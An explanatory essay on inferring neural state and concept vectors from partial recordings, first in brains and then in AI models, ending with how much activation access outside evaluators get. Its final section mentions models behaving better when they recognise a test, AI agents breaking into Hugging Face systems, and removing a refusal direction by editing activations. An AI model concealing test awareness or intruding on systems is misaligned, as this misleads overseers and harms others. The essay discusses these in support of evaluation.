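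The same ambiguity arises when the sessions share no neurons. Suppose a fourth neuron responds to brightness as neuron 3 does, and we record neurons 1 and 2 in one session and neurons 3 and 4 in another. We can reverse the sign of the state in one session and fit both recordings equally well, but this changes neuron 2's covariances with neurons 3 and 4 from 4 to −4. With more state variables, we could also rotate the state, so the missing covariances could take a range of values.

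Sessions that share no neurons can still be combined if they share conditions. If we show the same photographs in both sessions, the ones that raise neuron 2's activity also raise neuron 3's, so the covariance between the two neurons is positive. This works for brightness, which is a property of the photograph, but it wouldn't work for changes in an animal's alertness, which differ between sessions even when the photographs are the same.

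Nonnenmacher, Turaga and Macke (2017), in *Extracting low-dimensional dynamics from multiple large-scale neural population recordings*, point out that using the timing of activity can reduce the number of neurons that sessions need to share. A shared neuron has to match in both sessions both at one moment and in how its activity relates to later activity, which adds the rows $C_JA$, $C_JA^2$ and so on to the equations.

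Suppose we show a film in which dogs stay in view much longer than any change in brightness lasts, so that at each step 0.9 of the dog variable and 0.5 of the brightness variable remain. If the sessions share neuron 2, its rows are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), which are enough to align both variables. We match the slow part of neuron 2's activity in one session to the slow part in the other. If the sessions shared neuron 1 instead, its rows would be (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), which contain no information about brightness. Different time scales can help match state variables even when the sessions share no neurons, but the covariances would still not determine each variable's sign.

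### How well joining works

Nonnenmacher and colleagues fit the model by predicting covariances. Under the model, the covariance between the neurons' activity at one moment and their activity $k$ steps earlier is

$$\Lambda_k = C\,\Pi_k\,C^{\top},$$

where $\Pi_k$ is the same covariance for the state. At $k=0$, each neuron's private noise adds to its variance. The method minimises the squared differences between predicted and measured covariances, and skips every pair of neurons for which there are no measurements. The fitted model then predicts the missing ones.

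In a simulation with 1,000 neurons and ten state variables, two sessions shared 50 neurons. For pairs of neurons never recorded together, the predicted covariances correlated with the true ones at 0.99. Fitting only five state variables lowered this to 0.69, but fitting 50 still gave 0.96, so using too many is safer than using too few.

The overall correlation can be high even when some clusters are recovered poorly. The researchers also simulated a spiking network with ten clusters of neurons and recorded only some of the neurons in two of them. When they recorded 30%, the correlation for those two clusters fell to 0.32, while the correlation across all clusters stayed above 0.97. A concept carried mainly by the two clusters could be badly distorted.

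One test of the method on real data used images of a larval zebrafish's whole brain, with about 7.8 million voxels in 41 planes. The images were treated as two sessions that shared one plane, so the predictions could be checked against the full data. The method predicted the missing covariances with high accuracy. Fitting each session separately and then aligning the results gave a correlation of 0.71.

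Partial recordings can also be joined without an explicit state. Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019), in *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks from Many Partial Recordings*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then recorded ten random subsets of the neurons in one hidden layer, along with all the output neurons. They replaced each missing value with that neuron's average and trained a new network to predict the outputs.

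Recording about 20% of a layer at a time gave nearly the same error as recording all of it, with about the same total number of measurements. A single small subset gave poor predictions, but combining many of them largely made up for this. However, the digits are an easy task. When Arani and colleagues predicted a monkey's hand velocity from 172 neurons in its premotor cortex, accuracy rose with the number of neurons recorded at once, with no sign of levelling off.

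Teams led by Ye (2023), Azabou (2025) and Wang (2025) have since trained larger models across many recordings. These models often learn by predicting activity withheld from their input. Different animals share no neurons, so combining their recordings requires aligning them through shared stimuli, tasks or behaviour.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction*, worked out when accurate prediction means that a model has recovered the state. They define a state by the responses it would give to every measurement on a fixed list. Let $L$ be the smallest worst-case error in predicting the target measurements from the model's internal representation, and let $R$ be the same for the whole list. They prove that

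$$L \le R \le \omega(2L),$$

where $\omega(r)$ is the largest possible difference between two states whose target measurements differ by at most $r$.

The choice of targets therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the predictions. In the three-neuron example without noise, a model trained to predict only neuron 1 can do so perfectly and still lose all information about brightness. To predict neuron 3 perfectly as well, it must keep both variables. The theorem covers only measurements on the list, so it gives no guarantee about neurons that nobody recorded in any session.

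Zhang and colleagues also tried this on recordings from the hippocampal region of rats. Nobody knows the true state there, so they used the internal state of a trained model as a stand-in. Training a smaller model on the same prediction task improved its $R^2$ for recovering that state by only 0.024.

### Two circuits that look the same

A model fitted to a partial recording can predict the recorded neurons almost perfectly and still be wrong about how the network works. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, showed this with two simulated circuits of 500 neurons that keep a running total of their input. In both circuits, activity follows

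$$\tau\,\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + Wx + \text{input},$$

where $W$ holds the strengths of the connections and $\tau$ is the time over which a single neuron's activity fades.

The connections $W$ turn some patterns of activity into $\lambda$ times themselves, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $W$. Without input, such a pattern fades with a time constant of $\tau/(1-\lambda)$, which is very long if $\lambda$ is just below 1.

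A line attractor depends on one pattern of this kind. The input pushes activity along the pattern's direction, and the circuit sustains it there. A feedforward chain has no such pattern. Each pattern of activity drives the next and then fades, so the circuit retains its input for as long as the signal takes to travel down the chain. Each pattern can involve many neurons, so the chain may not be visible in individual neurons' activity.

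The researchers recorded 25 neurons from each circuit and fitted a linear model with five state variables. They then calculated a line attractor score, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the model's two longest time constants. Earlier studies had treated a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor.

| | Line attractor | Feedforward chain |
|---|---|---|
| Longest true time constant | 1,000$\tau$ | $\tau$ |
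| Next longest | 1.25$\tau$ | $\tau$ |
| True score | 9.6 | 0 |
| Score of the model fitted to 25 neurons | above 6 | above 6 |

Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, but the model fitted to the chain had a long-lasting pattern that the chain didn't have. A chain made from a few state variables can't sustain activity for long enough, so the fitted model can match the slow activity only with an eigenvalue close to 1.

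### Where the false persistence comes from

For circuits driven by random noise, Qian and colleagues derived the estimate exactly. With a very long recording and negligible regularisation, the connections estimated among the recorded neurons are

$$\hat W = W_{OO} + W_{OU}\,\Sigma_{UO}\,\Sigma_{OO}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activity, and $O$ and $U$ again stand for the recorded and unrecorded neurons. This is the same omitted-variable bias that affected the probe's weights.

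Suppose we record only one neuron, and let $v$ be its variance divided by the variance that its own noise would produce alone. The formula then gives $1-1/v$ as the estimated connection from the neuron to itself, so its activity appears to fade with a time constant of $v\tau$.

We can check this with a chain of three neurons in which the first drives the second and the second drives the third. Each neuron's variance is 1 plus its covariance with the neuron that drives it. The covariance of two different neurons is the average of the two covariances we get by replacing one or the other with the neuron that drives it. Because nothing drives the first neuron, any term that needs its driver is zero. The variances are therefore 1, 1.5 and 1.875. If we record only the last neuron, it appears to excite itself with a strength of 1 − 1/1.875, or 0.47, and to have a time constant of 1.875$\tau$. In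 fact it has no connection to itself, and its time constant is $\tau$.

The error grows with the length of the chain. For a long chain of $N$ neurons, $v$ is about $2\sqrt{N/\pi}$, so the last of 500 neurons appears to have a time constant of about 25$\tau$. If we record only the last several neurons, the fit approaches a shorter chain whose first neuron sustains itself indefinitely. That neuron takes the place of all the unrecorded ones before it.

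This error does not occur in symmetric networks, where any two neurons influence each other equally. Each of their special patterns fades without driving the others. For a single recorded neuron, $v$ is a weighted average of the values $1/(1-\lambda)$ for all the patterns. Its apparent time constant is therefore an average of the true ones and can't be longer than the longest. Qian and colleagues proved that the same limit holds for any number of recorded neurons.

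They also showed that a fit to a symmetric line attractor still finds a line attractor if its slow pattern is spread across many neurons and fades slowly enough. However, the fit can underestimate how long the pattern lasts. For a symmetric circuit with the eigenvalues in the table, their bound guarantees a time constant of only about 32$\tau$ from 25 neurons, while the true value is 1,000$\tau$.

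The problem also occurs in networks other than chains and with several fitting methods. In simulated networks whose connections had only two or three underlying patterns, models fitted to recordings of 5% of the neurons showed a false line or plane of persistent activity. In nonlinear networks, all four fitting methods tested produced oscillations that never died out, although the original networks had none. Adding 200 hidden neurons to the fitted model didn't remove the problem.

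For concept vectors, this means that activity can persist along a direction in a partial recording even if the network itself does not maintain that direction. Suppose a few recorded neurons stay active along the dog vector for several seconds after the photograph disappears. The vector may be exactly right for those neurons, but unrecorded neurons could be continuously driving them.

### Perturbing the network

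Stimulating neurons can distinguish the two explanations. If we briefly raise the activity of the last neuron in the 500-neuron chain, less than 1% of the change remains after 5$\tau$, whereas the model fitted to that neuron alone predicts that 82% will remain. In a line attractor, a change along the slow pattern would persist.

Experimenters have begun to test fitted models by perturbing neural activity in animals. Nair and colleagues had used such a model to argue that a line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus represents an aggressive state. Vinograd and colleagues (2024) later perturbed the activity and reported causal evidence for this idea.

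In monkey motor cortex, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues found that models with unrestricted connections predicted the effects of stimulation poorly. Models restricted to a few underlying patterns captured how activity quickly returned to its usual subspace. It isn't yet clear how precisely experimenters must target neurons to distinguish a line attractor from a chain.

### Using a wiring diagram

Knowing which neurons connect to each other also helps. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested this in a simulated larval zebrafish that responds to moving stripes. They recorded all 36 units they modeled, so their results don't show how well the approach works when some neurons aren't recorded.

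A language model wrote and improved programs that predicted the activity. The best program found without wiring information had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods, but it did much worse on a pattern of motion that it hadn't been trained on. It had largely missed the connections from an earlier group of neurons to a later one, and relied instead on nonexistent connections within the later group.

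The researchers then gave the search a description of the circuit, including which connections existed but not their strengths. The best resulting program recovered which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory, and their relative strengths. It estimated the neurons' influence on one another with less than one-thirtieth of the earlier error, and predicted activity much better for the new pattern of motion.

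Sensory input was also necessary, because without it even the true circuit predicted future activity worse than assuming that the average would continue. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore recommend giving models the activity of sensory neurons and testing them on new kinds of stimuli.

A list of connections might not be enough to distinguish the two circuits that Qian and colleagues simulated. They spread the chain's patterns across all 500 neurons, so almost every neuron connects to every other in both circuits, and the circuits differ in how strong those connections are.

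### Recording more neurons

Larger recordings reduce these errors, but slow processes may require very large ones. Dinc and colleagues studied a network with one state variable that moves away from zero and settles at one of two stable values, as in a decision. They calculated how accurately a recording of $M$ out of $N$ neurons gives the variable's initial growth rate. The typical error, relative to the true rate, is

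$$\frac{T+\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}{\rho}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{NM}},$$

where $T$ is the time scale of the state variable and $\rho$ is the correlation between how strongly each neuron affects the variable and how strongly the variable affects it. The table uses a million neurons with $\tau$ = 1 ms and $\rho$ = 0.9, as in their simulations.

| Neurons recorded | $T$ = 10 ms | $T$ = 100 ms | $T$ = 1 s |
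|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 480% | 4,700% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 150% | 1,500% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 45% | 450% |
| 900,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |

When the error is above 100%, we often can't tell whether the variable grows or shrinks. Slow variables are hard to estimate because they depend on a near-perfect balance between the neurons' natural decay and their input to one another, and a small sampling error upsets that balance in the estimate.

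The formula is optimistic in assuming that we know the true connection weights of every recorded neuron, which in practice we would have to estimate from activity. But it also describes a method that only records more neurons, without using a wiring diagram or perturbations to narrow down the answer. Dinc and colleagues add that reading the state at a single moment may take far fewer neurons than predicting how it will change.

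### Recovering a hidden state without its dynamics

An accurate estimate of a hidden variable doesn't show that a model has learned the process that controls it. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested this on the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how a nerve cell produces electrical pulses. The equations contain three hidden variables, $n$, $m$ and $h$, that determine how easily charged particles cross the cell's membrane. Each variable moves towards a value set by the voltage.

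The researchers trained models on only simulated current and voltage, then fitted a map from each model's internal state and the voltage to the hidden variables. In tests where the experimenter controls the voltage, the map recovered one of these variables, $m$, with an $R^2$ above 0.99. But the rate of change of $m$ implied by the models agreed poorly with the true rate. The average $R^2$ was 0.27 for models with three internal variables, 0.30 with five and 0.11 with six.

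Part of the explanation is that $m$ was easy to decode. The voltage alone predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.976, so a high score required little knowledge of the hidden process. A high score was also possible on the test of the dynamics, since two sets of coordinates computed from the true equations scored 0.995 and 0.970.

Fast variables also magnify small errors. In the equations, a variable with time constant $\tau_m$ changes at a rate of

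$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{m_\infty-m}{\tau_m},$$

where $m_\infty$ is the value towards which it moves. An error of $e$ in $m$ therefore contributes an error of $-e/\tau_m$ to its rate of change. If $\tau_m$ is 0.2 ms, an error of only 0.01 in $m$ changes the rate by 0.05 per millisecond. The fitted dynamics add an error of their own, which can cancel this one or make it worse. Zang and colleagues found that models that decoded $m$ almost equally well could therefore differ widely in how well they captured its dynamics.

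## Partial access to AI models

Brain recordings are partial because of the instruments, whereas recordings of an AI model are limited mostly by permission. The computer running the model briefly holds every activation in memory, and whoever controls that computer decides which activations to save and who may see them.

| What a researcher gets | What still works | What becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|
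| The weights | Every method so far, including steering and ablation | Nothing in principle |
| Activations from some layers | Difference of means, probes and unlabelled methods at those layers | Vectors for other layers; steering, unless the researcher can also change activations |
| Stored averages for each class | Difference of means | Probes, and tests on individual examples |
| Output scores for every word | The same methods on the last layer's state, in unknown coordinates | Vectors for earlier layers |
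| Text alone | Prompting, and counting replies | Any vector from the model's own activity |

Even people who have a model's weights often save only part of its activity. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer produces about 131,000 numbers per token. At two bytes each, the numbers for a million tokens take up 262 GB.

Stored averages take up almost no space, and two of them are enough to compute a difference of means. If someone also stores the covariance of all the activations, $\Sigma$, we can compute the discriminant, because $\Sigma^{-1}a$ points the same way as $S^{-1}a$. But someone has to choose the labels before storing the averages. We can't turn averages for dog photographs into averages for cat photographs, and we can't use stored averages to test a vector on held-out examples.

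### What output scores reveal

A language model finishes its computation by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. The scores are a linear function of the last hidden state $h$, which is the residual stream after the final layer:

$$z = U h.$$

$U$ has one row of weights per token. The model converts the scores $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Since $\log p_i - \log p_k = z_i - z_k$, someone who sees every probability can work out all the scores up to one constant per prompt. Subtracting one token's score from the rest removes the constant.

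Suppose our three neurons are the last hidden state of a model that describes photographs with a vocabulary of four words.

| Word | Score | Change with a dog | Change per unit of brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| "cat" | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 | −1 |
| "sun" | $x_2 + x_3$ | 1 | 2 |
| "park" | $x_1 + x_3$ | 1 | 1 |

The score for "park" always equals the sum of the scores for "cat" and "sun". An observer who sees only the scores can infer from this that the four scores are computed from three numbers. The same reasoning applies to a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 entries. After about 4,096 varied prompts, every new list of scores is a weighted sum of earlier lists, so the observer can infer the size of the hidden state.

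The observer still doesn't know $U$. For any invertible matrix $M$, the weights $UM^{-1}$ and the state $Mh$ give exactly the same scores as $U$ and $h$, so the scores determine the last hidden state only up to an unknown linear transformation. In 2024, researchers used the linear relationship between the hidden state and the scores to recover the hidden size of commercial models through their public interfaces, and in some cases the output weights up to such a transformation.

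A difference of means computed on the scores is $Ua$, because averaging and multiplying by $U$ give the same result in either order. For dogs it is (2, 0, 1, 1). That vector correctly describes how a dog changes the scores, but not which neurons respond to dogs. Multiplying by $U$ also changes lengths and angles. The cosine between the dog and brightness patterns is 0.5 in the three neurons and 0.77 in the four scores.

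Detection suffers only if we use the wrong method. As a readout of the scores, the difference of means has a squared discriminability of 36/122, or 0.30, compared with 0.67 when we use it on the neurons directly. The best probe loses nothing. In the unknown coordinates, the pattern is $Ma$ and the within-class covariance is $MSM^{\top}$, so

$$(Ma)^{\top}(MSM^{\top})^{-1}(Ma) = a^{\top}S^{-1}a.$$

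For example, 9 times the "dog" score minus 4 times the "sun" score is $9x_1 + 5x_2 - 4x_3$, the discriminant we computed from the neurons. Its squared discriminability is still 14/9.

Many real models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before computing the scores, so an observer cannot recover the original length from the scores. But the rescaling also helps the observer, because states of equal length lie on a sphere, which $M$ stretches into an ellipsoid. An observer who can fit the ellipsoid can undo the stretching and recover the states up to a rotation or reflection, which does not change the angles between concept vectors. Fitting an ellipsoid in 4,096 dimensions would take about 8.4 million lists of scores.

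Most interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, if any. Scores are then missing because they are low, which biases the averages upward. If the score for "dog" is 1 on half the photographs and 3 on the others, and the interface returns it only when it is 3, the visible scores average 3 instead of 2. Unrecorded neurons don't cause this problem, because an electrode misses a cell regardless of how active the cell is at the time.

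### Earlier layers and text alone

Output scores provide little information about activity in earlier layers. Later layers transform that activity nonlinearly and can discard information, so different activations in the middle of a model may lead to identical scores. Concept vectors often work best in the middle layers, while the last hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token. For example, after "The city of Chicago is in Canada", the next token may well be a full stop whether or not the model represents the sentence as false.

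A well-chosen prompt can make the scores reflect the concept. For example, we can ask the model whether the sentence is true and subtract the score for "No" from the score for "Yes". This difference is a linear probe of the last hidden state, whose weights are the "Yes" row of $U$ minus the "No" row. It measures the answer the model is about to give, which may differ from what a probe at an earlier layer would measure.

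Users can steer a model from outside only crudely. Adding the dog pattern to the last hidden state adds (2, 0, 1, 1) to the scores, so users can get the same effect through an interface that lets them adjust scores. This multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by $e^2$, about 7.4, in every photograph. A vector added at an earlier layer can have different effects in different contexts, because the later layers still process it.

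We can estimate a probability $p$ from text alone by asking the same question $n$ times, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 100 replies, the standard error for a probability of 0.5 is 0.05. But a word with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 99% chance of not appearing in any of those replies, so we can't estimate the scores of most words this way.

Prompting needs none of this, and in AxBench it steered better than any vector.

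### Borrowing a vector from an open model

Another approach is to compute the vector in an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and carry it over to the model of interest. Call the open model A and the other B. If we run the same texts through both, we can fit a map

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

by regression. The texts need no concept labels. They serve the same purpose as the shared stimuli that link brain recordings from different animals.

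Vectors for steering and vectors for detection then need different rules. A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement. Mapping $h_A + \delta$ and subtracting the mapped $h_A$ cancels the constant $b$ and leaves

$$\delta_B = M\delta.$$

A probe is a readout. To use A's probe on B's activations, we first have to map them back to A. With a reverse map $h_A \approx N h_B + c$, the score is

$$w\cdot(N h_B + c) = (N^{\top}w)\cdot h_B + \text{constant},$$

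so the carried probe is $N^{\top}w$, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the weights. If the two models have activations of different lengths, $M$ has no inverse and we must fit $N$ separately.

Suppose model A consists of our three neurons, and model B has neurons with activity $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 + x_3$. The dog pattern (1, 1, 0) becomes (2, 0, 1) in B, and the discriminant (9, 5, −4) becomes (9, 0, −4). If we transformed the discriminant by the rule for displacements, we would get (14, 4, 1), whose squared discriminability is 0.82 instead of 1.56. The rules for displacements and discriminants agree only if the map from A to B is a rotation or reflection.

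### How well vectors transfer

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on the three models in which they had found that different directions work best for detection and steering. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts made from Wikipedia sentences. They carried each model's truthfulness and sentiment vectors to each of the other two, which gave 12 combinations, and compared each carried vector with the target model's own.

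The carried probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC. The carried difference of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target's own difference of means. In 11 of the 12 combinations, it kept a smaller share than the probe did.

Before the experiment, the researchers set thresholds of 80% for strong sharing and 50% for weak sharing. By those criteria, nine of the 12 combinations were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the thresholds. In one combination only the probe transferred strongly, and in two both vectors did. The 12 combinations also reuse the same three models, so they are not independent tests.

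AUROC also overstates how much the probes kept, because it compresses differences near 1. A probe that drops from 0.97 to 0.90 keeps 85% of its above-chance AUROC but only 68% of its discriminability. The carried probes kept 65–79% of their discriminability, still a larger share than steering kept in nine of the 12 combinations.

Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variance in the target's activations on neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts about truth and sentiment. A probe can still work with a poor map if the activity the map preserves ranks the examples correctly. Steering may need a more accurate map because it has to change the activity that later layers use.

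A third concept gave a similar result. Sadeghi and Becker computed a vector for questions that a model failed to answer correctly in six attempts. Carried probes kept 89–96% of their above-chance AUROC. Steering with the carried vector made the target model decline more often to answer questions on which its wrong answers were unstable, but the increase was only 30–79% of the increase from the target's own vector. The sets of questions that the models couldn't answer overlapped only moderately, so perfect transfer would have been surprising.

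Other researchers have mostly transferred one kind of vector at a time. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced the two transfer rules and used them to transfer autoencoders, probes and steering vectors between different sizes of one model family. They tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so their results don't show which transfers better. Bello and colleagues (2025) and Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between sizes and across families. Gorbett and Jana (2026) mapped the final hidden states of one model so that another model's output weights could decode them.

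The method saves the work of labelling examples for the second model, but it can't be used if that model is fully closed, because all these maps require activations from both models. Full output scores would be enough to fit a map to the closed model's last hidden state, since the unknown linear change becomes part of the map. But anyone with those scores and labelled texts could compute the vector for that state directly.

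People without access to a closed model's activity can run its replies through an open model and apply a probe to the open model's activity. The probe may detect whether a reply is about dogs or sounds evasive. But it measures how the open model represents the text, so it can't show that the closed model represented its own reply as false.

### What outside evaluators get

In 2026, AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six team members can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

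OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Depending on the evaluation, they can receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these include source code, training data and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training). An evaluator who can run a checkpoint with their own code can record its activations, while one who can only request replies gets text.

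| Evaluator | Reported access | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as for risk assessment staff | Not specified |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints, and training, evaluation and monitoring records for one large training run | Not specified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, flagged behavior, tools for its own tests | Not specified |
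| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, transcripts and selected evaluations | Not specified |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and systems, to analyze model internals | Included |

Only Goodfire's arrangement clearly covers activations. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, says that Goodfire's access includes internal signals during training. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi comments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. It is useful for safety, but it isn't an outside audit in the usual sense.

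The other terms may allow some access to activations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* mentions permission to use some of its own tools on the models, and METR's access at Anthropic might include activations if the company's risk assessors work with them. The exclusion of architecture could limit this access, because the length of an activation and the number of layers that produce activations are both architectural details.

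### The case for giving evaluators activations, and the case against

The main argument for access is that a model's text can mislead. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limits of testing only a finished model. A model may recognize a test and behave better than in ordinary use, without mentioning the test. With access to activations, an evaluator could look for a direction that separates tests from real use, then change the activity along it and see whether the behavior changes. Tests differ from real use in many other ways, so this direction would need the same checks for confounds as any other concept vector.

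Evaluators also need some access to the model to check a company's own probes. Suppose a company monitors its model with a dog detector that really responds to brightness. An evaluator who receives only the detector's scores on the company's photographs might never discover this, but one who can choose new photographs could. The company could run the detector on those photographs and return only the scores, but the evaluator would need activations to compute a better vector.

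Probes could also help investigators choose which transcripts to read first, because a probe needs only one dot product per activation. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or lacked key details. Probes would make mistakes too, but probably different ones from the agents'.

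The companies' objections concern security and trade secrets. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company withholds architectural details from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share such details after internal approval when the need is serious enough. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI let OpenAI withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, Mother Jones reports. CNA notes that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks.

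The security objection is strongest against handing over the weights or letting people change activations freely. Someone who can change activations can remove the refusal direction from the running model, while someone with read-only access can only compute it. Evaluators at both companies also work on company equipment, so the activations can stay on site.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because even one activation, or a concept vector computed from activations, reveals the model's hidden size. A company could hide the size by letting evaluators submit labelled texts to a tool that computes the vector internally and returns only test results, such as the AUROC, which reveals nothing about the model's size. The evaluators would then have to trust the tool or inspect its code.

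Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should receive. For now, each agreement sets its own terms. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks at OpenAI, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.
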